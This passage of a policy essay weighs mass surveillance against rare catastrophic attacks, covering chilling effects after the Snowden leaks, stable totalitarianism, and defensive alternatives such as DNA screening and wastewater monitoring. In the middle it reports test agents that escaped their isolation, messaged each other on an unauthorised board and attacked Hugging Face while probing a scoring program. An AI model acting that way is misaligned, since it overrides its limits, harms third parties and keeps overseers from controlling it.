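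Leaks a few months later made it possible to test them. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents about the NSA's internet surveillance that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency, had leaked. In *Chilling Effects*, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) examined whether people then avoided sensitive Wikipedia articles. He took 48 articles that matched the terrorism keywords on a US Department of Homeland Security list, including "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. He fitted one trend line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after, then measured the gap between them.

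| Articles | Immediate change in views in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | Down almost 30% | Still rising slowly |
| The same without "Hamas" | Down just under 20% | Changed from rising to falling |
| The 31 most sensitive | Down over 25% | Changed from rising to falling |
| 25 on security agencies, for comparison | Almost none | Rising slightly |

Penney left out the article on Hamas because two wars in Gaza had pushed its readership to more than ten times the usual level. He chose the most sensitive articles by asking 415 internet users to rate the topics. They rated how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online, and the average was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. That is below the midpoint of 3, so most topics didn't frighten the typical user much.

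*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, points out that Penney's figures covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That shift could explain a gradual decline, but it doesn't explain well a sudden drop that spared the articles on security agencies, since their readers were presumably moving to phones too.

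Wikipedia's parent foundation used Penney's work in a lawsuit against the NSA. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, Alan Salzberg (2019), a statistician hired by the government to respond, objected that Penney's model assumed a single change in readership in June 2013 instead of looking for when readership changed. He found that readership of 35 of the 48 articles had peaked before May 2013. He also argued that the comparison articles were unsuitable because their readership had followed a different pattern before the leaks, and that data up to 2018 showed no lasting decline.

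Counting peaks is a weak test, because an article that was most popular in 2012 could still have lost readers in June 2013. Salzberg's better point is that total readership, excluding the Hamas article, was highest in April. Two brothers bombed the Boston Marathon on 15 April, and a fertilizer plant exploded in Texas two days later. Interest in bombs would probably have faded by the summer even without Snowden's disclosures.

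In response, Penney examined the most sensitive articles separately (*Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, 2019). He reported that views of "car bomb", "dirty bomb", "ammonium nitrate" and a similar article rose until June and then dropped. "Ammonium nitrate" had about 138,000 views in April, compared with an average of 49,000 in March and May. Penney replaced the April figure with that average and still found a drop in June. This adjustment corrects for the spike in one article, but not for the effect of the Boston bombing on the others.

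The Snowden leaks probably deterred some people from looking up sensitive topics, but it is uncertain how many, since an earlier MIT study cited by The Signpost found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by only 5%. There is little reason to believe that the effect lasted for years.

Almost everyone who reads about dirty bombs is harmless, so nearly all the readers whom monitoring deters will be harmless too. Defenders of monitoring can say that they want to deter people from researching bombs, and most of these readers lose little by skipping an encyclopedia article. But a man who has disturbing thoughts about violence may lose much more if he is afraid to describe them to anyone, including a chatbot.

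Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of chatbot users. OpenAI could do one by comparing the number of conversations on sensitive subjects before and after August 2025, when it announced that it might refer users to the police. The effect might be larger than on Wikipedia because people confide in chatbots, or smaller because they are used to companies collecting their data.

### How the FBI used its recordings

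Self-censorship harms people even when officials behave well, and officials sometimes behave badly. In October 1963 the US attorney general, Robert Kennedy, approved FBI wiretaps on Martin Luther King, officially because one of King's advisers might be a secret communist. The FBI also hid microphones in King's hotel rooms and recorded evidence of affairs. In November 1964 it sent him a tape with an anonymous letter, which he took as a suggestion to kill himself. A Senate committee investigated the campaign in the 1970s.

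The United States was a democracy at the time, and Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, had approved the wiretaps. The FBI had obtained its powers for another purpose and used them against Martin Luther King, whose politics its director hated. But the case also shows the limits of the FBI's power. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act while the wiretaps were in place, and the Senate eventually published what the FBI had done. Critics who fear a lasting tyranny need a reason to think that this kind of correction could stop working.

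### Caplan's stable tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan offers one in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited. He starts by asking why the worst regimes of the twentieth century didn't last. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he points out that Hitler lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. So a totalitarian state that avoids military defeat still has to get through changes of leader.

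According to Caplan, the existence of other countries makes it hard for a totalitarian regime to secure loyal successors. A regime that isolates its future leaders falls behind its rivals, but if it lets them see how people live elsewhere, they may lose faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals, and its officials would have no freer countries to envy. Caplan therefore regards movement towards world government as the main political danger, and any technology that solves the succession problem as the main technological danger. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, lists surveillance technology among the things Caplan thinks could make such a regime stable.

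This argument challenges Bostrom's proposal for general protection, which depends partly on global governance. Caplan thinks people could adopt a world government because of exaggerated fears of disaster and end up with something worse. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise warns that attempts to reduce other global risks could lead to totalitarianism in new ways.

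In a post on Econlib (2008), Caplan quotes his estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He admits this involves guesswork and says he has never lost a night's sleep over it. 80,000 Hours puts the risk much lower.

North Korea fits Caplan's theory poorly. It has passed power from father to son twice, and it has survived next to a much richer and freer country with the same language. This suggests that totalitarian rule can outlast its founder even without a world government, and that freer neighbours are a weaker safeguard than Caplan believes.

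### Cheaper watchers

Surveillance used to require many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of 16 million, or one for every 180 people, and a huge network of informants. The state had to pay all those people, and any of them might have had doubts about the work.

AI can do much of the reading and listening. By one estimate, people speak about 16,000 words a day, or roughly 8 million tokens a year. In 2025 some small AI models could process text for about 10 cents per million tokens. At that price, analysing everything a person said in a year would cost less than a dollar, though recording and transcribing it would cost more.

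AI can also help people build surveillance systems. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, Hussain (2026) tested ChatGPT with 55 plainly worded requests about subjects such as hidden microphones, facial recognition and tracking people online. It gave substantive help with 33 of them, though the requests weren't a representative sample, and building a working system takes much more than instructions. Hussain also cites a February 2025 OpenAI report about banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media, which was meant to find human rights demonstrations and pass the information to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI could discover this only because it monitored its users, so watching an AI company's customers can sometimes protect people from a state.

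Cheap surveillance alone doesn't make a regime permanent. East Germany's regime collapsed within months in 1989, despite the Stasi, because its leaders would not or could not use enough force to save it. A government that used AI for surveillance would still need people to make arrests, unless machines could do that too.

### Comparing two unknown risks

A surveillance system might lower the chance of a catastrophe and raise the chance of a lasting tyranny. Let c be the yearly catastrophe risk that it removes, t the yearly tyranny risk that it adds, and k how bad the tyranny would be compared with the catastrophe. Leaving aside all other costs and benefits, the system is worth having only if:

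c > k × t

Caplan's chapter gives a rough value for t. He writes that his 5% estimate would fall to 0.1% if the number of independent countries never decreased, and would rise to 25% if only one country were left. Spread evenly over a thousand years, 0.1% is about one chance in a million each year, and 25% is about one in 3,500. So if moving to a single world government caused the whole difference, it would add a yearly risk of about one in 3,500.

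In the earlier example of a surveillance system built in advance, c was one in 2,000. If the tyranny and the catastrophe are equally bad, that system passes the test. If the weapon is only half as likely to appear, c is one in 4,000 and the system fails. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, or whether both are a hundred times too high.

The historical record can't settle the question because both dangers would be new. No individual has ever had a weapon that could destroy civilization, and no government has ever ruled the world. Suppose that 30 democracies have each had large-scale digital surveillance for 25 years, and that none has become totalitarian because of it. Those 750 years of experience would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above about one in 250 for each country. We couldn't tell from them whether the risk was one in 3,500 or one in a million.

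Emphasising how much is at stake doesn't help the case for surveillance either. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) calculates that if humanity would otherwise last a million years at about its present size, some 100 trillion people have yet to live. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction therefore means an expected loss of 100 million lives. But a tyranny that lasted just as long would blight the same 100 trillion lives. Anyone who uses these numbers to justify surveillance must also use them to measure its dangers.

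The comparison is easier for defenders of narrower measures. A rule that companies must check who is ordering DNA, for example, would give a future dictator very little, while cameras around everyone's neck would give him almost everything he needed. A defender of the cameras has to show that they would prevent much more than the DNA rule, and pointing to how terrible an engineered epidemic would be isn't enough to show that.

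### Who should be watched first?

If capability is the reason for watching people, it makes sense to start with those capable of the most harm. Some governments have nuclear weapons, and governments killed tens of millions of their own people in the twentieth century. New technology doesn't necessarily change who can do the most harm. Schneier observes in *The Quick vs. the Strong* that hackers, dissidents and criminals adopt new tools faster, but that large institutions, once they catch up, have more power for those tools to magnify.

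AI companies also rank well above their customers. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability. METR, which investigated the attack, reported that the test involved about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised, and more than half of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

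The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The year before, OpenAI had flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account. If it can pick out one worrying customer, it should be able to notice when its own agents send each other tens of thousands of messages.

The attack also undermines the idea that the danger comes mainly from a few people with terrible intentions. A well-known company caused the harm by accident, and no member of the apocalyptic residual was involved, so screening people for malice would not have prevented it.

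Defenders of monitoring individuals can reply that governments and companies already face restraints that a lone attacker doesn't. A president usually wants to survive, so the threat of retaliation may deter him. A company has shareholders, employees who can talk to journalists, and a reputation to protect. Step 3 of the argument, that punishment doesn't work, applies only to people who can't be deterred. This reply is fair for deliberate attacks by states, but fear of punishment does much less to prevent accidents that a company doesn't foresee.

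The reply also doesn't address how much monitoring intrudes on people. Unlike watching a billion customers, reading the logs of a company's own agents doesn't intrude on anyone's private life, and only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Monitoring powerful institutions because of what they could do also has a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants in countries that have promised not to build a bomb, without needing evidence that any of them plans to break the promise.

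None of this means that individuals should be exempt. An AI company could watch its agents and also scan its customers' requests for help with viruses. But someone who supports the scanning because of the harm customers could do, yet opposes inspecting the company, needs to explain why the two cases differ.

### Can the public watch the watchers?

The science fiction writer David Brin thinks the public should be able to watch the people who watch them. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he imagines two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the pictures, while in the other anyone can, and the police headquarters has cameras too. Brin argues that cameras will spread regardless of the law, so people should worry less about hiding from them and more about making sure everyone can use them.

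Schneier objected in 2008 that information is worth more to people who already have power. If a police officer demands your identification, seeing his doesn't help you much, because he can still arrest you. Brin's idea has nevertheless worked in some cases. After a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis in 2020, the first police statement described a "medical incident". A 17-year-old's video of the killing contradicted it, and a jury later convicted the officer of murder.

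Mutual transparency is harder to apply to AI misuse. If an AI company published the conversations its classifiers had flagged, everyone could check whether its staff were treating users fairly. But they could also read any dangerous instructions that had got through and the private thoughts of thousands of innocent people. The company could safely publish statistics, such as how many accounts it reported and how many reports led to charges, but the public would have to trust someone to check individual cases.

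A judge could do some of that checking by deciding whether to issue warrants. A warrant normally requires evidence about a particular person, so it can't authorise scanning everyone for what they might do. The law could instead require a warrant later, for example before the police may see a conversation that software has flagged. This would slow urgent investigations unless emergencies were exempt, but officials would then be tempted to call many things emergencies.

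Without warrants, the public must rely on officials to follow their own rules. Under a 2008 law, the NSA collects the messages of foreigners abroad, including those they exchange with Americans. FBI staff may search this collection for an American's name only if they have a good reason. A court opinion released in 2023 showed that FBI staff had improperly searched for 133 people arrested around the time of the 2020 racial justice protests, and for more than 19,000 donors to a candidate for Congress.

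Auditors could find these searches because the system recorded them. After the FBI tightened its procedures, searches for Americans fell from almost 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 57,000 two years later. So audits can make a large difference, although they came too late for the people whose names the FBI had already searched. In 2024 a proposal to require a warrant for most such searches failed in the House of Representatives on a tied vote of 212 to 212.

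Engineers can also limit how much reviewers see. Anthropic's Clio, for example, hides individual conversations from analysts. Apple went further in 2021 with a plan to detect child abuse images that customers uploaded from their phones to its cloud storage. Software on the phone would compare each picture with a list of known abuse images, and cryptography would prevent Apple from seeing any matches until an account had about 30.

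Critics replied that a government could order Apple to add other pictures to the list, such as political posters. Apple promised to refuse, but the cryptography couldn't enforce that promise, because it limited how much Apple saw but not what the software searched for. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. An AI company that built a similarly careful system to find people asking about deadly viruses would face the same problem if a government later told it to look for people organising a protest.

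## Can society be made safe without watching everyone?

A society could accept that it won't find every dangerous person and try to make attacks fail or do less damage. It could also try to keep the most dangerous inventions from becoming available.

### Why Schneier gave up on security

Schneier, who used baseball bats to explain when punishment is enough, accepts step 1 of the argument for monitoring. He expected in 2013 that a hobbyist would one day be able to explode a nuclear weapon or print a lethal virus. But he thinks tighter security will fail anyway, for these reasons:

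1. Technology strengthens attackers and defenders, but attackers usually benefit first. Laws and bureaucracy don't slow them down, and destroying something is easier than protecting it.
2. Society has survived because attackers couldn't do enough damage to bring it down.
3. As they become able to do more, frightened people accept more surveillance and more bans.
4. These measures stop amateurs better than professionals, and none of them is perfect.
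5. Once one person can destroy everyone, a single failure anywhere in the world is enough.

People might therefore accept a police state and have somebody destroy them regardless.

Suppose eight attackers a year would succeed if nobody stopped them. Security that stops 99% of them leaves an 8% chance of disaster each year and a 91% chance over 30 years. Security that stops 99.99% leaves a 2.4% chance over the same 30 years. Nearly perfect security could therefore protect people for a very long time, so imperfection alone doesn't mean that security must fail. Schneier's better argument is that an attacker can work in whichever country polices him least, which makes 99.99% very hard to reach.

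His own answer is resilience, meaning systems that can survive a devastating attack. He points out that the United States survived Hurricane Katrina's destruction of New Orleans. But New Orleans had the rest of the country to help it, and a virus that spread everywhere would leave no undamaged region to send food or doctors. Resilience would then have to work during the disaster, by keeping water, power and food supplies going so that people who survived the virus didn't die when services collapsed. That could reduce deaths from 20% of humanity to 10%, which is below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Resilience couldn't help if an attack killed everyone.

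Schneier admits that resilience may provide only "additional time", since technology will keep advancing. That time is still worth having if people use it to build better defences.

### Buterin's case for defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to speed up the development of technologies that make defending easier than attacking. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that this would protect freedom as well as lives. Governments would have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch every hacker if computers were more secure, and less reason to pursue people who spread a disease if vaccines arrived faster. He thinks Switzerland can leave so much power to its cantons and voters partly because its mountains make it hard to invade.

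His follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), contrasts this approach with Bostrom's freedom tag. Buterin objects that central authorities are often dangerous themselves, citing how long the World Health Organization took to accept that COVID-19 spreads through the air. Defences that thousands of people build and run separately don't all fail when one authority makes a mistake.

Defence against an epidemic also has an advantage over surveillance, because it doesn't have to be nearly perfect. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If cleaner air halves that number, and masks and staying at home cut the rest by 40%, each person infects 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 others, and the outbreak shrinks until it ends. That takes a 70% reduction in infections, whereas a surveillance system that stopped 70% of attackers would still let three in ten of them start an epidemic.

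The margin is much smaller for a very contagious disease. If each person would infect 15 others, as with measles, the defences have to prevent more than 93% of infections. An attacker who released a virus in many places at once could also infect a lot of people before the outbreak faded. But the defences also work against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents.

Buterin concedes that defence may come too late. The criticism he found most compelling came from people who expect superintelligent AI within a few years, which would leave little time to rebuild the world's defences. If legal liability weren't enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. The restriction would apply to industrial-scale hardware, so laptops wouldn't need surveillance chips. It could slow the development of new models, but it would do little to stop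 someone from using a dangerous model they already had at home.

### Delay, detect, defend

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT who co-founded SecureBio, has written the most detailed plan for biology. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he predicted that within a decade tens of thousands of people would be able to start a pandemic single-handedly. The trial in which few beginners completed even the core laboratory tasks is a reason to doubt that number, although he was mainly counting people with scientific training. Most of his plan would be useful even if the number is wrong.

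Delay means keeping dangerous knowledge and materials from spreading while defences are being built. One part is compulsory screening of all synthetic DNA orders, which he thinks could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. Public lists of what to screen for could give attackers ideas, so he wants a system that compares encrypted orders with a secret list. Scientists could add newly discovered dangers to that list without making them public.

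Every pandemic grows exponentially for a while, and this growth can be detected without knowing in advance which germ to look for. A laboratory would sequence all the genetic material in wastewater from airports and aircraft, and software would look for any sequence that was rapidly becoming more common. The system could therefore catch even a slow, symptomless infection like early HIV. It would reveal that somebody on a flight was infected but not who, making it much less intrusive than a camera around everyone's neck.

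Defence has to rely on preventing infection, because vaccines take too long. Governments had set a target of producing a vaccine within 100 days of sequencing a new virus, but the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected about a quarter of Americans in its first 100 days. Esvelt therefore wanted protective equipment for the workers who supply food, water, power, policing and health care. It would have to be comfortable enough to wear all day and reliable enough that they would go to work during an epidemic that killed most of the people it infected. Nobody had developed such equipment, though he thought it required no fundamental advances.

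Esvelt estimated in 2022 that American wastewater monitoring would cost less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic global version might cost tens of millions. Equipping one in seven Americans would cost less than $300 per person, or about $15 billion in total. Bostrom's panopticon would cost about $1.2 trillion a year worldwide.

The lamps that Esvelt recommends look less affordable. They give off a type of ultraviolet light that kills germs and appears not to penetrate living skin or eyes, but in 2022 they cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square metres. If each office worker has ten square metres, that is $1,000 to $2,000 per worker a year. By his figures, common infections cost the American economy about $2,000 per worker a year, so at the upper price the lamps would have to prevent every infection to save as much as they cost. He expects a newer kind of lamp to be far cheaper,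 but its efficiency first has to improve at least fiftyfold.

Progress since then has been uneven. By 2025 SecureBio was sequencing wastewater from several American cities, and *d/acc* reported advances in vaccines whose designs anyone can use. But in a trial in four Australian care homes, which Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues published in 2025, germicidal ultraviolet lamps in shared areas did not clearly reduce respiratory infections on the main measure, though another analysis suggested a fall of about 12%. Residents also share bedrooms, meals and carers, so lamps might work better in offices, but employers will want evidence of that before they pay for them.

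Esvelt thinks a society needs some surveillance. Until the defences are ready, he wants intelligence agencies to monitor extremists who would welcome mass death, and their links to people with the skills to cause it. The agencies would need some evidence of intent, or at least of ideology, before they started watching someone, so they would miss a biologist who kept his views to himself.

### Repairing software before criminals attack it

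In computer security, defenders can use much the same AI as attackers. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $150 a task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

A defender benefits from using the same tool as an attacker, provided the defender searches first. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the tool can find 90. If the defender finds and repairs those 90, an attacker who later runs the same tool finds nothing, because it misses the remaining ten. An attacker using an unrelated method would probably find some of those ten. The defender has to search again whenever a better model appears, which is one reason to give vetted defenders early access to new models.

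Defenders must also take responsibility for the problem, and many don't. A hospital, for example, may use equipment whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Buterin suggests making owners liable if an AI system hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would give them a reason to secure it, though a small clinic might need money and help more than the threat of a lawsuit.

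Some protections don't depend on finding each flaw. Programs that run inside a web browser, for example, can't freely read files on the user's computer, so a malicious one does less damage. Buterin also points out that anyone who could break into the right digital wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, yet most of it had not been stolen in over a decade. Thieves have still taken billions, so this is evidence that good defences are possible, but not that most people have them.

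### The price of a fireproof world

In *Which Future?* (2026), Michael Nielsen, a physicist who now writes about science and technology, compares this strategy to fire safety. He observes that societies use materials that burn less easily, install alarms, enforce building codes and pay for fire brigades, rather than trying to make matches safe by controlling what people can light with them. He suggests that societies might have to protect buildings against germs in a similar way if biological disasters became common enough.

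The comparison also shows that defence can be expensive. Nielsen reports that, as of 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, or nearly $1,000 per person. That is about seven times the $140 at which Bostrom thought his panopticon would become affordable. People pay it because fires are common and most of the measures don't interfere with their private lives. It would be harder to persuade them to pay as much to prevent an attack that has never happened.

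Fire codes also developed over centuries, often after a terrible fire had shown what was wrong with the existing code. Nielsen warns that technology reveals new threats faster than a society's institutions can organise defences against them. A single engineered epidemic might do too much damage for anyone to learn from it as people learned from fires.

### Is faster progress a defence?

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economic growth and technology, thinks Bostrom draws the wrong lesson from his urn metaphor. Tabarrok argues that dangerous inventions have antidotes, such as vaccines for engineered viruses, and that a free and growing society finds them sooner. Developing many inventions at once makes an antidote more likely to arrive with the danger or before it, and developing them faster shortens any dangerous period between the two. Growth also makes people rich enough to afford protection.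 He thinks a global surveillance state would make people less safe, because rulers trying to stay in power would suppress inventions that threatened them and develop weapons for themselves.

One reader replied that Tabarrok wasn't really disagreeing with Bostrom, because a black ball of the "easy nukes" kind is by definition an invention that devastates civilization by default. An invention isn't a black ball if masks or vaccines would save everyone from it. Tabarrok answered that this definition makes the case for surveillance trivial, since Bostrom has assumed away the alternatives.

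The reply is logically correct, because Bostrom's conditional can be true even if no black ball exists. An example of a danger that vaccines could stop doesn't refute it. But Tabarrok is right that the definition doesn't settle what a government should do. A government doesn't know whether a new technology is a black ball, so it has to compare the chance that defences will work with the chance that surveillance will.

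Another reader raised a more damaging objection, that an antidote doesn't protect anyone until people have it. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once in one place, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Suppose a dangerous invention arrives in year 10, its antidote arrives in year 14, and distribution takes three years, leaving people exposed for seven years. If research goes twice as fast, the inventions arrive in years 5 and 7, but distribution still takes three years, so people are exposed for five. Faster research shortens the exposure in this example but doesn't halve it, and the danger starts five years earlier. Speeding up distribution, or working on the antidote first, would help more.

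Tabarrok doubts that governments can choose well between technologies, because the results of research are hard to predict. Governments do often choose badly, but they don't need a detailed forecast to see that better ventilation is safer to promote than a method for making viruses deadlier.

### Leaving the discovery unmade

Esvelt (2021) argued in testimony to the US Congress that governments should limit both the number of known pandemic viruses and the number of people able to acquire them. He said that, as far as anyone knew, nobody yet had access to a credible pandemic weapon, but that thousands would if researchers identified suitable viruses.

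Esvelt proposes a treaty modelled on the nuclear test ban. It would forbid the few kinds of experiment that show whether a virus could cause a pandemic, and allow other work on vaccines and treatments. This is much narrower than the relinquishment Joy wanted, and it would restrict far fewer people than monitoring would. By his count, fewer than a dozen powerful countries had funded such research, whereas tens of thousands of people might be able to use the results. If the results don't exist, nobody needs to watch those people for signs that they will misuse them.

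The researchers whom the treaty would restrict want to prevent natural pandemics, and knowing which animal viruses are dangerous could help. Esvelt answers that most such viruses will never infect people by themselves. Assuming a 1% chance each year that somebody deliberately releases each identified virus, he calculates that the research would cause a hundred deaths for every one it prevented. The 1% is a guess, and if the true figure were a hundred times lower, the research would cause about as many deaths as it prevented. At any figure below that, it would prevent more deaths than it caused.

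Esvelt has practised some restraint himself. When he thought of a way to spread an engineered gene through an entire wild species, he told nobody until he was confident that a second engineered gene could overwrite the first. He and his colleagues later reported the first laboratory test only because the overwriting had worked. The delay slowed science little, but he was able to wait because no rival published first.

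Competition usually makes restraint much harder. Suppose ten laboratories could do a dangerous experiment, and each has a 5% chance of publishing it in any year. The chance that all of them hold back for five years is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If a treaty cut each laboratory's yearly chance of publishing to 0.5%, the chance that all hold back would rise to 78%. A researcher who holds back may also lose the credit to one who doesn't, and a paper that one journal rejects as too dangerous can go to another. Esvelt therefore wants leading journals to reject papers that any of them has refused as too dangerous, and wants institutions to insure themselves against causing a catastrophe, so that risky work costs more.

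Countries also compete, and Buterin argues in *d/acc* that holding back is unstable because whoever cheats most gets ahead, though he accepts that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have worked so far. Pandemic viruses may be another exception, because a state can't aim one at its enemies without endangering its own people. Esvelt says a rogue state could easily fake the results of experiments the treaty bans, so nobody would believe its claims without independent proof. The treaty could therefore achieve a lot just by stopping reputable scientists from publishing.

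Restraint is less likely when dangerous knowledge is also profitable. Nielsen points out that gene therapy needs viruses that can enter human cells and evade the immune system, abilities an attacker would also want. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. This made the model bad at designing them, but the model is open, and Nielsen thinks it nearly certain that others could easily train the missing knowledge back in.

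### What each measure does to the number of attacks

In the worked example at the start, the number of successful attacks was N × w × s, where N is the number of people able to attack, w is the share of them who try, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Interception then removes a share q of the attempts.

| Measure | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Not making or publishing a dangerous discovery | Lowers N |
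| Screening DNA orders | Lowers N |
| Monitoring extremists | Raises q |
| Cleaner air, masks and repaired software | Lowers s |
| Detecting outbreaks early | Lowers s if people can contain the outbreak, and otherwise the number of deaths |
| Resilient food, water and power supplies | Lowers the harm from each successful attack |
| Faster growth and open research | May lower s through better defences, but may also raise N |

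None of these does much to reduce w, the share of people who want to attack and aren't deterred, although an attacker who expects to fail may not try.

In the harder case from that example, a billion people have the technology, 1,000 of them attempt an attack each year and 10% succeed, which makes 100 successful attacks. If better defences halve s to 5%, the number falls to 50. It also falls to 50 if defences stay the same and the police intercept half of the attackers. But the police would have to find those 500 people among a billion, and they will wrongly suspect many others, whereas cleaning the air or repairing a program doesn't require anyone to decide who is dangerous.

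The advantage of interception is that an attacker in prison can't try again. If an attacker makes up to three attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, halving that chance to 5% leaves him with a 14% chance of eventually succeeding. If the police instead have a 50% chance of arresting him before each attempt, his chance of eventually succeeding is about 8%.

None of these measures is nearly enough alone to reach the example's target of 0.01 successful attacks a year, but their effects multiply. If restraint and screening cut N by a factor of 100, defences cut s by a factor of ten, and targeted policing stops 90% of the remaining attempts, the total falls by a factor of 10,000, from 100 attacks a year to 0.01. No single measure has to be 99.99% effective, and none requires watching a billion people.

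These factors are invented, apart from the hundredfold reduction, which is Esvelt's hope for DNA screening. Multiplying them is also valid only if the measures fail independently. An attacker clever enough to get round the screening may also be better at hiding from the police and choosing a weapon the defences don't stop. The measures that lower N and s will have little effect if somebody discovers a weapon that needs no special materials and that no defence can stop, which is the case Bostrom had in mind.
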